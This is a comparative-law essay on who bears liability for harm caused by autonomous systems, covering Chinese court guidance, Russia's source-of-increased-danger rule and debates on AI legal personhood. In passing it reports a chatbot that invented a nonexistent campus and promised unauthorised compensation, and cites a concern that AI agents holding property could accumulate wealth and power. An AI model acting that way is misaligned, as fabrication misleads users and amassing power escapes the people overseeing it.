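# How civil-law, socialist-law and common-law traditions allocate responsibility for autonomous systems

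## What are the legal traditions, and what does allocating responsibility involve?

An autonomous system is a machine or software agent that selects actions without step-by-step human instruction. Examples include driverless taxis, warehouse robots and programs that place orders for customers. When one injures a person or destroys property, courts have to decide who is responsible, using rules that legislators and judges mostly made for factories, employees, animals and cars.

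The rules for allocating responsibility vary by country. Comparative lawyers group legal systems into broad traditions. The civil law of continental Europe descends from Roman law and rests on codes. In the common law of England and its former colonies, court decisions make much of the law. The Soviet Union developed socialist law, which China, Vietnam and others copied. Scholars disagree about whether socialist law still exists as a separate tradition.

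### What "responsibility" covers

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain, retold in *Responsibility in the Thought of F.A. Hayek*, to show that the word "responsibility" has several meanings. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job, and for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it. A criminal court found him responsible for negligence, and in separate proceedings a civil court held him responsible for the lives and property lost. Each of these kinds of responsibility can exist without the others.

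When a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, the law has to decide separately who had a duty to prevent the accident, who compensates the pedestrian, what must be proved, and whether anyone is punished. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report for the European Commission, proposed that operators should have a duty to choose the right system for the task, monitor it and maintain it, and that producers should have to keep monitoring their products after sale. The compensation often comes from an insurer that had no part in running the robot. A court may or may not require proof of carelessness, so a company that took every precaution may still owe damages. The state may also punish someone. For example, a technician who forged the brake test can go to prison even if the insurer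 has paid in full.

A Beijing case shows a court deciding separately who must apologise and who must pay. National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Copyright* (2025) recounts that a voice actor named Yin sued five companies after discovering that a text-to-speech product imitated his voice. The Beijing Internet Court ordered the platform that used the voice and the software company that made the product to apologise. It ordered the software company and the media company that had handed over his recordings to pay him. The other two companies, both intermediaries, owed him nothing.

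### Who pays, on what standard, and in what share

Three of the companies did not have to pay Yin because the court found them not at fault. This is fault liability, under which the defendant pays only if it acted intentionally or without due care, so the pedestrian recovers from the delivery company if she shows that it skipped the robot's maintenance. Under presumed fault, the defendant pays unless it proves that it took due care, so the company loses if it cannot produce its maintenance records. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it was not at fault, subject to a short list of defences, so the company pays even if its records are perfect.

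The difference between fault and presumed fault matters most when nobody can reconstruct what happened, because the rule then determines which side loses. Strict liability has long existed in several traditions. English lawyers cite *Rylands v Fletcher*, the 1868 decision about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine, and Russian lawyers cite the "source of increased danger", a Soviet category for activities that people cannot fully control. No major system uses one standard for everything, and the Expert Group recommended that Europe keep all of these standards. Countries differ mostly in which activities fall under each standard.

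Often several parties are liable at once. Suppose a court assigns 70% of the pedestrian's €100,000 loss to the robot's developer and 30% to its deployer, the company that uses it. Under joint and several liability, which continental lawyers call solidary liability, the pedestrian may collect the whole €100,000 from the deployer. Under proportionate liability, she collects €30,000 from the deployer and must seek the other €70,000 from the developer. A party that has paid the victim may have a claim against the others, called recourse, which lets a deployer that paid everything demand €70,000 from the developer. If the developer is bankrupt, or is in a country where the judgment can't be enforced, the €70,000 loss falls on the deployer under joint and several liability and on the victim under proportionate liability.

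The Beijing Internet Court applied the joint rule to a bookseller that had commissioned a live-streamer, who advertised its books with an AI copy of an educator's voice. The court held the bookseller liable together with the streamer because, although it had not made the video, it could have checked it and stood to profit from it. The Expert Group also favoured joint liability towards the victim. For recourse between the liable parties, it preferred separate shares, except for firms that market or technically combine their products as one unit. If two such firms together bear 70% of a loss and one of them fails, the other owes the whole 70% to the party seeking recourse.

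### What autonomy changes

In *Responsibility for AI*, Turner examines the existing rules on negligence, product liability, vicarious liability (an employer's liability for its employees), contract, insurance, no-fault compensation schemes and criminal law. Turner finds that each could apply to autonomous systems, but that each presents difficulties because AI can act in ways that nobody could foresee.

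Autonomous systems pose the most direct problem for fault liability, which requires a court to find a careless human choice. A system that learned its behaviour from data may do damage through an action that no one chose or could have listed in advance. Any carelessness then lies in how people tested the system, selected it or left it running. One company may train the model, while another builds it into a product, a third supplies updates and a fourth deploys it, and each can plausibly blame the others. The victim may be unable to tell whether a sensor, an update or a user's setting caused the harm.

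There is still disagreement about how serious this is. The Expert Group concluded in 2019 that the laws of EU member states gave victims at least basic protection, but that someone hurt by a machine might recover less than someone hurt by a person doing the same job. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, wants strict liability for high-risk systems with a single responsible operator, so that victims would not have to work out each contributor's role. Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, look instead for the rule that best suits each party in the chain, because they think liability should encourage every human involved to take care. They assumed that systems would not run fully on their own in the foreseeable future. That assumption is less plausible now, though people still decide what to build,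 buy and switch on.

### Codes and precedents

"Civil law" here means the tradition of systems like those of France and Germany, where a lawyer with an accident case starts with a code. Lawyers also use the term for private law, the rules on claims between private parties, as opposed to criminal law. Under one broad sentence of the French Civil Code, any act that harms another obliges the person at fault to repair the harm. Section 823 of the German code instead lists what it protects, namely life, body, health, freedom, property and other rights. If a software agent causes a stranger financial loss without damaging anything the stranger owns, the French sentence covers the case, but in Germany the victim would have to find another provision. Where a code is vague or does not cover a question, judges rely heavily on scholars' commentaries.

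An English or American lawyer starts from decided cases and argues that the new facts resemble the old ones. The modern English law of negligence grew from *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a 1932 decision that made a manufacturer answerable to a consumer who had no contract with it. The traditions also differ in procedure, which *Is Socialist Law Really Dead?* (Partlett and Ip, 2016) describes as inquisitorial in civil law, where the judge leads the inquiry, and adversarial in common law, where the parties lead it.

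The contrast between civil law as code-based and common law as judge-made is easy to overstate. French judges built a broad strict liability for things from a few words in their code, and decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court formally bind other courts. Britain used a statute to deal with insurance for automated vehicles in 2018.

### How far Chinese judicial documents bind

China has a code too, but its judges also work under documents that the Supreme People's Court continually issues. Foreign readers can easily mistake the advisory ones for law.

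Judicial interpretations are general rules on applying a statute, not tied to a particular case, and they are law for the courts. According to a summary of the court's 2021 rules by the legal information site China Justice Observer, the court's Adjudication Committee must adopt each interpretation, and a judge who relies on one must cite the statute first and then the interpretation. Each is titled an interpretation, provision, rule, reply or decision, so a document's title is a fair guide to its authority. It is unclear how far interpretations bind anyone outside the courts, according to *Remarks on the Amended Arbitration Law at the Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre* on the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor. A commission of the national legislature may require changes to an interpretation.

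On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court released its first document on AI disputes, an "opinion", which is a policy document without the force of law. Its 24 articles clarify fault, platform liability and evidence, according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026). The court did not issue a binding interpretation because it intends interpretations to last and drafts them slowly, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's AI Policy Document* (2026), and because the judges had not agreed on some points, such as copyright in AI output. Judges are still unlikely to ignore the opinion. China Justice Observer's *Knowing Judicial Documents in China* (2020) calls opinions, notices and meeting minutes highly persuasive. For example, judges may not cite minutes as the basis of a judgment, but they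 may reason from them. A judge who follows the AI opinion will probably base the judgment on the Civil Code and use the opinion to interpret the Code.

Guiding cases come closest to precedent. The Adjudication Committee approves each one, and by May 2024 it had published 229. Courts must "consult and follow" them in similar disputes and must respond when a litigant cites one. Practice does not support the claim by Guo Feng, a former judge quoted in Supreme People's Court Monitor, that they are "de facto binding". Courts did not respond to a litigant's citation in 524 of 806 disputes from 2019 to 2021 whose published judgments mentioned an identifiable guiding case. In more than a decade, no known appeal judgment has expressly overturned a decision because the lower court ignored a guiding case.

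Typical cases have even less authority. Courts publish them to instruct other judges and the public, and they are not binding, though selection by the Supreme People's Court adds weight, as it did for Yin's voice case. By contrast, Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes a typical case, published by the Hangzhou Internet Court in December 2025, in which a generative AI service did not count as a "product" and so was not subject to strict product liability. Other Chinese courts remain free to disagree. The Supreme People's Court also runs a database, which held 4,338 edited cases when Supreme People's Court Monitor counted them, but its rules do not define how these "reference cases" rank against the other kinds.

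### Is socialist law still a family?

René David, the French comparatist whose classification shaped the field during the Cold War, treated socialist law as a separate family alongside civil (Romano-Germanic) law and common law. He asked whether a lawyer trained in one system could work with the concepts of another, and whether the two systems served the same kind of society. Soviet law resembled civil law in its concepts but differed in its purpose. Soviet legislators ranked state property above private property, and firms made the contracts that the central plan required. In Lenin's theory, law was a political tool and courts were "transmission belts" for Party policy.

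Even before the Soviet Union fell, the American scholar John Quigley argued that little still separated socialist law from civil law. Afterwards, most textbooks dropped socialist law as a category. Partlett and Ip quote Hein Kötz, who called it "dead and buried" in the 1990s, and John Merryman, who held in the same decade that it had only ever been a superstructure on a civil-law foundation.

Russia fits Merryman's description well. The first part of its Civil Code, adopted in 1994, begins with general provisions and then covers property and obligations, an order familiar to German lawyers. Its first article lists the inviolability of property and freedom of contract among the code's basic principles. Russia therefore meets both of David's tests for a continental system, which is why comparatists usually class it as one.

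China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, takes its main categories from German law too: a general part, the "juristic act" (a declaration meant to create or change rights), and the division between rights in things and claims against persons. These ideas reached China through Japan before the communists took power. According to a commentary from the research institute Carnegie, Soviet advice after 1949 left this foundation in place because Soviet law had the same one. The Chinese drafters departed from the German model by giving liability for wrongs and personality rights a book each. They also kept separate provisions for state, collective and private ownership, a Soviet way of classifying property.

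Partlett and Ip accept that private law has converged, but argue that socialist law survives in public law. Roughly ten thousand Soviet advisers came to China in the 1950s, and the 1954 constitution closely copied Stalin's of 1936. When Deng Xiaoping rebuilt the legal system after Mao's death, he turned to people with Soviet training. Partlett and Ip find three lasting imports: a constitution centred on the state, punishment by administrative agencies, and central supervision through the courts and the procuracy, a prosecution service that also oversees legality. China's judicial interpretations fit their argument, since the Soviet Supreme Court issued similar general explanations and Russia's still does.

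Partlett and Ip trace these institutions to the tsars, which makes "socialist" a doubtful name for them. They also limit their study to formal law and do not assume that Chinese practice resembled Russian practice. Fu, Gillespie and colleagues (2018), in *Socialist Law in Socialist East Asia*, likewise observe that Asian states copied Soviet models with varying faithfulness.

The socialist-law label predicts little about compensation. Russia and China share the Soviet inheritance, yet Russian jurists writing about AI favour strict liability, while China has made fault its general rule. The label predicts more about punishment and prevention, because a company that deploys a dangerous system in China has to deal with administrative agencies and procurators whose powers follow the Soviet pattern, whatever the Civil Code provides about damages.

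## Can the machine itself be held responsible?

No major legal system lets an injured pedestrian sue a delivery robot. To be sued, the robot would need legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties in its own name, including owning property and owing money. Lawyers have argued for more than thirty years about whether some machines should have it. The answer matters for compensation because the robot might then owe damages that a company would otherwise owe.

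### The argument for personality

The case for legal personality starts from companies, which own property, make contracts and pay damages without having a mind. The law evidently does not require one, but several Russian opponents of robot personality argue as if it did. *Transformation of Legal Personality* (Amelin, Channov and colleagues, 2022) quotes Gracheva and Aryamov, who hold that a robot cannot be a legal person until it has consciousness and a will of its own, and Ponomareva, who adds that a robot has no sense of guilt. A company has no sense of guilt either, and although its will arguably comes from the people who run it, the law also recognises persons who cannot direct their own conduct. *Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligence* (Rybin, 2025) gives the example of an adult whom a court has declared incapable, who depends entirely on a guardian but is still a legal person.

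Autonomy can leave a court with no careless human to blame. Amelin and colleagues expect courts to treat some unforeseeable actions by robots as force majeure, an accident for which nobody is liable, and they think such events will become common enough to make the law unpredictable. Strict liability largely avoids this problem because the deployer is liable whether or not anyone could have foreseen the robot's action.

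A legislature that can create a company out of a registry entry and some capital could make a robot a legal person in the same way, and the robot would then pay for harm out of its own assets. Legal logic does not rule this out, but victims would not necessarily be better off.

### Europe's "electronic persons"

The best-known version of the idea appears in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution passed that February by 451 votes to 138. It asked the European Commission to study several ways of dealing with harm by robots. Most were financial: compulsory insurance, compensation funds, limited liability for companies that paid into a fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The last was to give the most sophisticated robots, "in the long run", the legal status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

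The Parliament was more cautious than this phrase suggests. The resolution placed responsibility on humans "at least at the present stage", and proposed that a robot's trainer bear more of it the longer the training lasted. It also opposed limiting compensation for a personal injury merely because a machine had caused the injury, so a cap would presumably have applied only to property damage. Its definition of a smart robot required at least a minor physical body, which would have excluded a software agent trading on a stock exchange.

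The idea of giving machines legal personality soon lost support in Brussels. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against it in 2018. In 2019 the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies concluded that it was unnecessary for liability purposes. The European Parliament took the same view in its October 2020 resolution on civil liability for AI, reasoning that harm by an AI system nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with it.

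### Russian and Chinese proposals

In 2016 the Russian lawyers Vladislav Arkhipov and Victor Naumov drafted a bill to amend the Civil Code for the technology investor Dmitry Grishin. It would have let an owner designate a suitable robot as a "robot-agent", which would have separate property, acquire rights in its own name and answer for its debts with that property. The bill never became law. Its drafters did not regard robots as persons in a fuller sense. Amelin and colleagues cite them for the view that legal personality requires emotions, by which the drafters meant an ability to experience rights and obligations.

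Laptev (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Liability for its Work*, considered giving robots the status of legal entities, and treated the personality of AI in "cyberphysical space" as a separate question. Laptev also set out short-, medium- and long-term stages for legislation. In a passage quoted by Rybin, Laptev expects that AI will soon exist independently of any particular robot or computer and move around the internet in a "cloud". That was a good prediction, but AI that isn't tied to one machine makes legal personality harder to administer. A registrar can assign a number to a robot, but it is much less obvious what to register when a developer runs thousands of copies of one model and replaces the model every few months, or which copy would own the money.

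Other Russian writers have proposed AI "units" and "quasi-subjects" with some of the capacities of a person. In a 2024 dissertation on legal responsibility and AI, supervised by Arkhipov, Fedoruk asks whether these terms are needed or whether existing law already covers the harm (*Институт юридической ответственности в контексте развития технологий искусственного интеллекта*).

Chinese scholars have had a similar debate. Yuan Zeng argued in 2017 that AI should have legal personality because it can act independently, but that this personality should be limited because AI can bear the consequences of its actions only to a limited extent. In 2018, Yang Lixin proposed an "artificial quasi-personality" for robots. Under this proposal, a robot remains a thing in law and the rules on defective products govern the harm it does, so the new status changes very little for the victim.

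### A machine that acts for someone else

The German legal sociologist Gunther Teubner offered a more modest version in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2018). Because software agents mostly act on behalf of people and companies, Teubner thinks they need only enough legal capacity to act as someone's agent, not full personality or money of their own. If a purchasing program ordered a thousand printers, the order would bind the company using the program. If the program injured someone in a way that would be wrongful for a human assistant, the user would be liable as an employer is for an employee, even after choosing and supervising the program carefully.

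Under section 278 of the German Civil Code, a contracting party answers for the fault of the persons it uses to perform the contract. A program is not a person, so the rule does not cover it. Teubner's proposal to give programs partial legal capacity would close this gap. A legislator could also close it by extending section 278 to machines, without giving them a new legal status. Teubner's proposal requires a test for when a machine has behaved "wrongfully", and courts might find it hard to judge a program by what a careful human would have done.

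Rybin finds a comparable model in Roman law, which treated slaves as property but let them take part in some obligations from which their masters benefited. A master could also entrust a slave with a fund, the *peculium*, and a creditor who had dealt with the slave could generally recover from the master only up to the value of that fund. If the slave had committed a wrong, the master could hand the slave over instead of paying damages. A similar rule for robots would favor deployers, who could settle a claim for a fatal accident by surrendering the robot.

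In the common-law world, the debate usually starts with Lawrence Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992). Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit. One objection was that an AI could not compensate the beneficiary if it mismanaged the property. Solum answered that it could carry insurance, which is still the main reply to the objection that machines have no money.

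### Sukhanov's objection

Evgeny Sukhanov, a civil-law scholar at Moscow State University, argues in *A Draft Law on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Law Issues of Digitalization* (2026) that the main obstacle to holding a machine responsible is its lack of property. He thinks the argument about will and consciousness overlooks that participants in private law need property of their own to make contracts and pay for the consequences. In his view, even basic principles such as the equality of the parties and freedom of contract presuppose participants who own something.

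A company can be held responsible because its founders set aside some of their property for it, and creditors can claim against that property, though generally not against the founders. AI owns no property that creditors could claim against. Sukhanov classes AI as a kind of computer program, an object of copyright, and concludes that it cannot, in principle, have civil personality.

Sukhanov also suspects that attempts to make AI a person reflect a wish among developers, and the companies that use their products, to transfer to it their own liability for its unpredictable results. He would instead make the possessor strictly liable, as for other sources of increased danger. He praises almost nothing in the Russian government's 2026 AI bill except that it does not make AI a person, and he has doubts even about that. The bill would protect intellectual works "created by an automated system".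 Because Russian copyright law requires a human author, he reads this as a possible attempt to recognise AI as a rights-holder indirectly.

### Would a fund answer him?

Legal personality for robots seems possible in principle. A robot owns nothing, but neither does a company until somebody gives it capital, and a legislator could require the same for robots.

Amelin and colleagues describe a scheme in which experts would calculate how large a fund each robot, or series of robots, needs, based on its hardware, software, field of use and how well people can control it. The manufacturer or owner would pay the money in, and nobody could switch the robot on without it. After a payout, someone would have to top up the fund before the robot could work again. Amelin and colleagues then expect the robot to acquire limited ownership of the fund, later the right to earn and spend, and eventually a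 place in an ever wider range of legal relations. They agree with Sukhanov that separate property distinguishes a person from a thing, but they think a robot could have such property.

His suspicion about liability is better founded. Suppose a robot with a fund of €200,000 causes €1 million of harm. If the victim can claim only the fund, she bears €800,000 of the loss herself, while a deployer that would have owed the full million under strict liability loses at most what it paid in. If the deployer remains liable for the rest, which Amelin and colleagues allow for, the victim can recover everything, but then legal personality achieves little that compulsory insurance for the deployer would not. The Expert Group warned in 2019 that a fund would in effect cap liability, and that victims would respond by pursuing claims against the people behind the electronic person.

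Businesses can already use companies to limit their liability. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), the defendant had divided a taxi fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. New York's highest court held that this was not enough, by itself, to make him personally liable to a badly injured pedestrian. A supporter of legal personality for robots could argue that robot-persons would be no worse, but that would not help injured people recover their losses, and every deployer would get the same protection without having to set up several companies.

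A fund would be most useful where nobody can identify the robot's owner, which Amelin and colleagues expect to become more common. However, if a robot has a registered fund, its owner is probably on the register too. For robots without a registered fund, many countries have a model in the guarantee funds that compensate people hit by untraced drivers without making the car a legal person.

Insurance cannot give the machine itself a reason to behave. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) discusses the work of Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that advanced AI systems should perhaps be able to own property and make contracts so that the law can hold them to account. An AI agent with goals of its own would need money or computing power to pursue them, and a court could take these away. The analogy with companies is weaker here, because fines on a company work by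 worrying its managers and shareholders. The article calls for small-scale trials to find out whether the threat of a fine would change an AI agent's behaviour. It also acknowledges the danger that such an agent would use its property rights to accumulate wealth and power. This argument is more interesting than the one about compensation, and Sukhanov does not address it, but it gives no reason to release the deployer from liability.

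### Where the law stands in 2026

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China has held that an AI is not a civil subject and cannot make a declaration of intent (Li 2026, *Can you sue AI for lying?*). In June 2025, a user named Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot promised compensation. Liang sued the developer, but the court held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the developer either. Teubner's partial capacity might have led to a different result on the promise, depending on whether the developer had authorised the chatbot to make such offers.

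The Supreme People's Court's September 2026 opinion on AI disputes also assigns responsibility to humans and companies. According to People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), judges who find that AI output infringes copyright are to determine the liability of developers, providers and users. When someone uses AI to make an invention, the inventor is the natural person who contributed creatively to its substantive features.

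In the United States, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills against legal personality for AI since 2022. Four have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Tennessee's law dates from April 2026. The General Assembly's draft defined "person" to include a corporation and to exclude artificial intelligence, algorithms, software and "any type of machine", and FastDemocracy, a legislation tracker, records the same exclusion in the enacted version. Oklahoma's House passed such a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

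Some US legislators share Sukhanov's worry. Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from legal personality. Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) describes its aim as outlawing the defence "it wasn't me, the AI did it". In November 2026, Trau (2026) thought Ohio was unlikely to pass any AI regulation before its December deadline (*Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*). James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Kentucky legislator has proposed a law under which AI could not be a person or be used to avoid criminal liability. The Ohio bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, has also invoked the religious belief that only humans are made in the image of God.

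These laws probably do little for victims. AI was not a legal person in any of the four states beforehand, so no company could have escaped liability by claiming that its AI was liable instead. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a 2026 summary of research on the bills, argues that a ban does not improve corporate accountability and that clarifying who is liable would help more. The enacted bans also leave open a workaround through company law. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that a founder could set up a limited liability company, bind it by its operating agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw. The company would remain a legal person, but the program would in practice run it. AI Frontiers notes that the four laws do not address whether non-persons may run corporations, though the Ohio bill would bar AI from corporate office.

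According to AI Frontiers, the American laws mainly stop judges from recognising AI personality on their own. Judges in countries with a civil code can sometimes recognise new legal persons too. In 2001 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that an ordinary civil-law partnership could have its own rights and duties, although the civil code did not say so.

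## Why do Russian jurists treat AI as a source of increased danger?

If a robot cannot owe damages, a person or a company must. Many Russian civil lawyers think a long-standing rule already covers AI. Article 1079 of the Civil Code makes whoever possesses a "source of increased danger" strictly liable for the harm it causes, even if nobody was careless. Sukhanov thinks AI plainly qualifies because people cannot fully control it, so using it makes harm more likely. The Supreme Court defines a source of increased danger in almost the same words.

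### From railways to Article 1079

The idea dates back at least to an 1878 statute of the Russian Empire, which made railways and steamship companies compensate injured people unless the company could excuse itself. Article 404 of the Russian republic's 1922 civil code turned this into a general rule for any person or enterprise whose activity was especially dangerous to others. Its examples included railways, trams, factories, dealers in flammable materials, keepers of wild animals and builders. A defendant could escape liability by proving force majeure, or that the victim had acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

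The 1964 code kept the rule in Article 454, adding car owners to its examples and removing wild animals. The victim's gross negligence was no longer a complete defence, but a victim's carelessness could still reduce or defeat a claim, depending on how serious it was.

Article 1079 has been in force since 1996, and its rule changed little in the transition to a market economy. It names vehicles, machinery, high-voltage electricity, nuclear energy, explosives, strong poisons and construction work, but, like its predecessors, it gives these only as examples. A court can therefore add a new danger without waiting for the legislature, which is a large part of the article's appeal to people writing about AI.

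### What counts as a source, and who possesses it

On 26 January 2010 the Plenum of the Supreme Court, its judges sitting together, issued general guidance on claims for death and injury. The guidance treats any activity as a source of increased danger if it creates an "increased probability of causing harm because people cannot fully control it". It also expressly allows judges to recognise sources that Article 1079 doesn't mention.

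The harm must also come from the dangerous properties of the source. The Plenum gives the example of a passenger who opens the door of a parked car and hits someone walking past. The car is a source of increased danger, but its door injured the passer-by as any door might. Similarly, a pedestrian struck by a moving delivery robot can rely on Article 1079, but one who trips over the same robot when it is switched off at the kerb probably has to use the general rule in Article 1064, which lets the defendant avoid liability by disproving fault.

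The possessor is whoever lawfully holds the source of increased danger, as owner, tenant or on some other legal basis. An employee who drives the company's lorry is not its possessor, so the employer pays for the harm it causes. By the same reasoning, a technician who supervises twenty robots from a control room should not be liable as their possessor.

The possessor of a source of increased danger is not liable if it proves that someone else took the source unlawfully. The thief is then liable instead, though a court may hold both liable if the possessor's fault made the theft possible. Lawyers wrote this rule for stolen cars, but it would transfer fairly easily to a hacker who takes over a fleet of robots. The company's liability might then depend on how well it had protected its passwords, which would make fault relevant again.

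The possessor has few defences. Force majeure and the victim's intent are complete defences. Gross negligence by the victim reduces the award, but courts may not deny all compensation for death or injury because of it. Courts may also reduce what an individual defendant owes in light of their finances. Amelin and colleagues expected judges to treat some unforeseeable robot actions as force majeure, but that would be hard to reconcile with Article 1079. Russian lawyers usually understand force majeure as an extraordinary external event, such as an earthquake, whereas a robot's unexpected decision comes from within the source of danger for which the possessor is responsible.

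### Several possessors

Under Article 1080, people who jointly cause harm are jointly and severally liable. A court may divide the liability into shares only if the victim requests it and the division is in her interests. Article 1079 applies the same principle to possessors whose sources of increased danger collide and injure a third party. Whoever pays can then seek recourse under Article 1081, where the court sets each party's share by degree of fault, or equally if it cannot determine fault.

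The possessors themselves have much weaker claims. Suppose a driverless lorry and an ordinary car collide and no one is at fault. A passenger in the car can claim her whole loss from either possessor. The car's owner can claim nothing from the lorry's possessor, because claims between possessors depend on fault, and the 2010 guidance gives neither compensation when neither was at fault. Russian supporters of strict liability for AI tend to describe its benefits for pedestrians or patients. But a large share of the people who suffer injury or financial loss from driverless vehicles will be other motorists, whose claims will still depend on finding a careless human.

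### Does software without a body qualify?

There is hardly any dispute about a delivery robot, because machinery is on the list of sources of increased danger whether a person or a program steers it. The dispute matters for software that reads X-rays, sets insulin doses or trades shares.

Soviet scholars disagreed about what a source of increased danger is. Boris Antimonov, in a 1952 book, and later Olimpiad Ioffe treated it as a kind of activity. Oktyabr Krasavchikov, writing in 1966, treated it as a material object with harmful properties that people cannot completely control. The object theory always had difficulty with high-voltage electricity, which is not a solid object. It also excludes a program as such, though the computer running it might qualify. Diagnosis by software could qualify under the activity theory. The Plenum's 2010 definition begins with activity and then adds the use,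 transport and storage of objects with the same properties, so the activity theory now has the stronger case.

The limits of the category are less clear. An accounting package is a computer program too, and nobody proposes strict liability for those. The Plenum's test requires both incomplete control and an increased probability of harm. A chatbot that invents a restaurant's opening hours meets the first requirement but probably not the second. As evidence that AI is dangerous, Sukhanov cites the government's own bill, which required regard for the likelihood of harm to people's lives, health, reputation and property. This shows that the drafters worried about risk, but not that every AI system is riskier than other software. His one example from practice, a dispute between the Pentagon and the American developer Anthropic over its model Claude, doesn't show that either.

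A court could more plausibly decide use by use, and hold that a program controlling an insulin pump is a source of increased danger while one that recommends films is not. But a deployer would not know which rule applied to it until somebody had been hurt. It is also somewhat unclear whether Article 1079 covers purely financial harm. The article refers to harm in general, but everything on its list threatens bodies and physical property. Applying it to a trading program that loses a client's savings would extend it well beyond those examples, and the client would normally have a contract to sue on.

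### Should the developer pay instead?

Possession made sense as a test for liability with factories and cars because the possessor usually had some control over them. A company that buys a delivery robot can decide where to send it and when to service it, but it cannot inspect what the driving software has learned, and the developer may change that software overnight. Some Russian proposals would therefore recognise a separate "autonomous source" of increased danger and move liability from the possessor towards the developer.

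Sukhanov keeps possession as the test for liability but reads "possessor" broadly. He includes operators of AI systems, owners of AI services and, "under certain conditions" he does not specify, developers. One obvious condition is that the developer runs the model on its own servers. If a hospital only sends images to a developer's computers and receives diagnoses back, calling the developer the possessor is at least as natural as calling the hospital that. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download has no comparable control over the copies, so it would be odd to say that the developer possesses them.

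Existing product liability law covers only some claims against developers. Articles 1095 to 1098 of the Civil Code make the seller or manufacturer strictly liable for defects, but only when somebody acquired the goods for consumer purposes. A family injured by its own household robot can therefore sue the manufacturer without proving fault. A pedestrian hit by a robot that a delivery firm bought for its business has to rely on Article 1079 against the firm, or on the general fault rule against the developer.

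Moving liability entirely to developers would make matters worse for some victims. The pedestrian can read the delivery firm's name on the robot, but the developer may be abroad or may have closed. Developers also don't choose which pavements their customers' robots use. It seems better to treat both companies as possessors, jointly liable to the victim, because she could then sue whichever one she can find, and the companies could resolve any dispute about the software afterwards. The Civil Code would already support this if courts accepted Sukhanov's broad reading of "possessor".

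### The bill of March 2026

The Russian government's first attempt at an AI statute took the opposite approach. On 18 March 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development published a bill "on the foundations of state regulation" of AI and invited comments until 15 April. According to a summary by the law firm KKMP, the bill sets out four roles: model developer, system operator, service owner and user. The operator was roughly what is elsewhere called a deployer. According to a separate KKMP note, a company that builds on somebody else's model through a programming interface would have been an operator, and also a service owner if it gave outside users access.

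Article 11 of the bill would have held everyone involved liable under existing Russian law, each in proportion to its own fault. Developers, operators and service owners would have been liable for an unlawful result only if they "knew or should have known" that it was possible. They would have escaped liability by proving that they had taken exhaustive measures to prevent it and had complied with the law. Users would have been liable for intentional acts and for breaking the terms of the service. Operators and users would also have been exempt if the harm resulted from force majeure, the victim's intent, hidden defects, or unlawful acts by others that they could not have foreseen and prevented.

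Article 11 would thus have replaced the joint and several liability of Article 1080 with proportionate liability, so a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot could no longer have recovered her full loss from the deployer. If the deployer and the developer had both taken every available measure and the robot still hit her, she would have recovered nothing, even though Article 1079 exists for exactly this kind of accident.

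Russian law already used degrees of fault in this area, but to decide what defendants could recover from one another after the victim had been paid. The bill applied this rule for claims between companies to the injured person.

The drafting was also poor. The clause relied on "investigative actions" to establish what a company knew, but that term comes from criminal procedure, and a civil court hearing a damages claim conducts no such actions. KKMP's summary suggests that knowledge would be presumed unless such an investigation disproved it, while Sukhanov reads the clause as requiring proof of knowledge. The phrase "unlawful result" also suits a chatbot that produces banned text better than a robot that breaks someone's leg.

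The operator's right of recourse was nearly useless. An operator that had paid the victim could recover from the developer if it proved that the harm came exclusively from defects that existed at handover and that the operator could not have detected with reasonable care. But hidden defects already excused the operator from paying the victim. An operator able to prove its recourse claim would therefore usually have had a complete defence against the victim and no payment to recover.

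The ministry's approach has some merit. Developers of general-purpose models cannot list all their uses, so strict liability for every bad result would be open-ended. The bill's stated aims also included faster development of AI, and a company can at least plan around a duty to take precautions. These are reasons to limit which AI uses fall under strict liability, but they do not explain why a pedestrian should recover less when injured by a driverless van than by one with a driver.

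### The objections and the July act

Sukhanov's main objection is that Article 11 contradicted itself. It required liability to follow existing law but replaced strict liability with fault-based liability, and joint liability with separate shares. He also says it conflicted with contract law. Under Article 796 of the Civil Code, a carrier that loses or damages cargo is presumed to be at fault, and under Article 401 a business is generally liable for breaking a contract even without fault. Both rules apply whether or not the lorry has a driver. On his reading, Article 11 left out both rules, so a customer whose goods disappeared from a driverless lorry might have been worse off than if they had disappeared from an ordinary one.

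He understands why developers would like to avoid paying for accidents that are nobody's fault, but sees no justification for letting them. He is right about the contradiction, given the wording of Articles 1079 and 1080. A later federal statute can make exceptions to the Civil Code, but this one purported to make none.

On 23 April the Presidential Council for the Codification and Improvement of Civil Legislation, an advisory body of senior civil lawyers, concluded that it could not support the bill. It added that the text could not in principle replace or change the existing private-law rules. The March text was still the ministry's draft at that stage, although Sukhanov writes as though the government had already sent it to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament.

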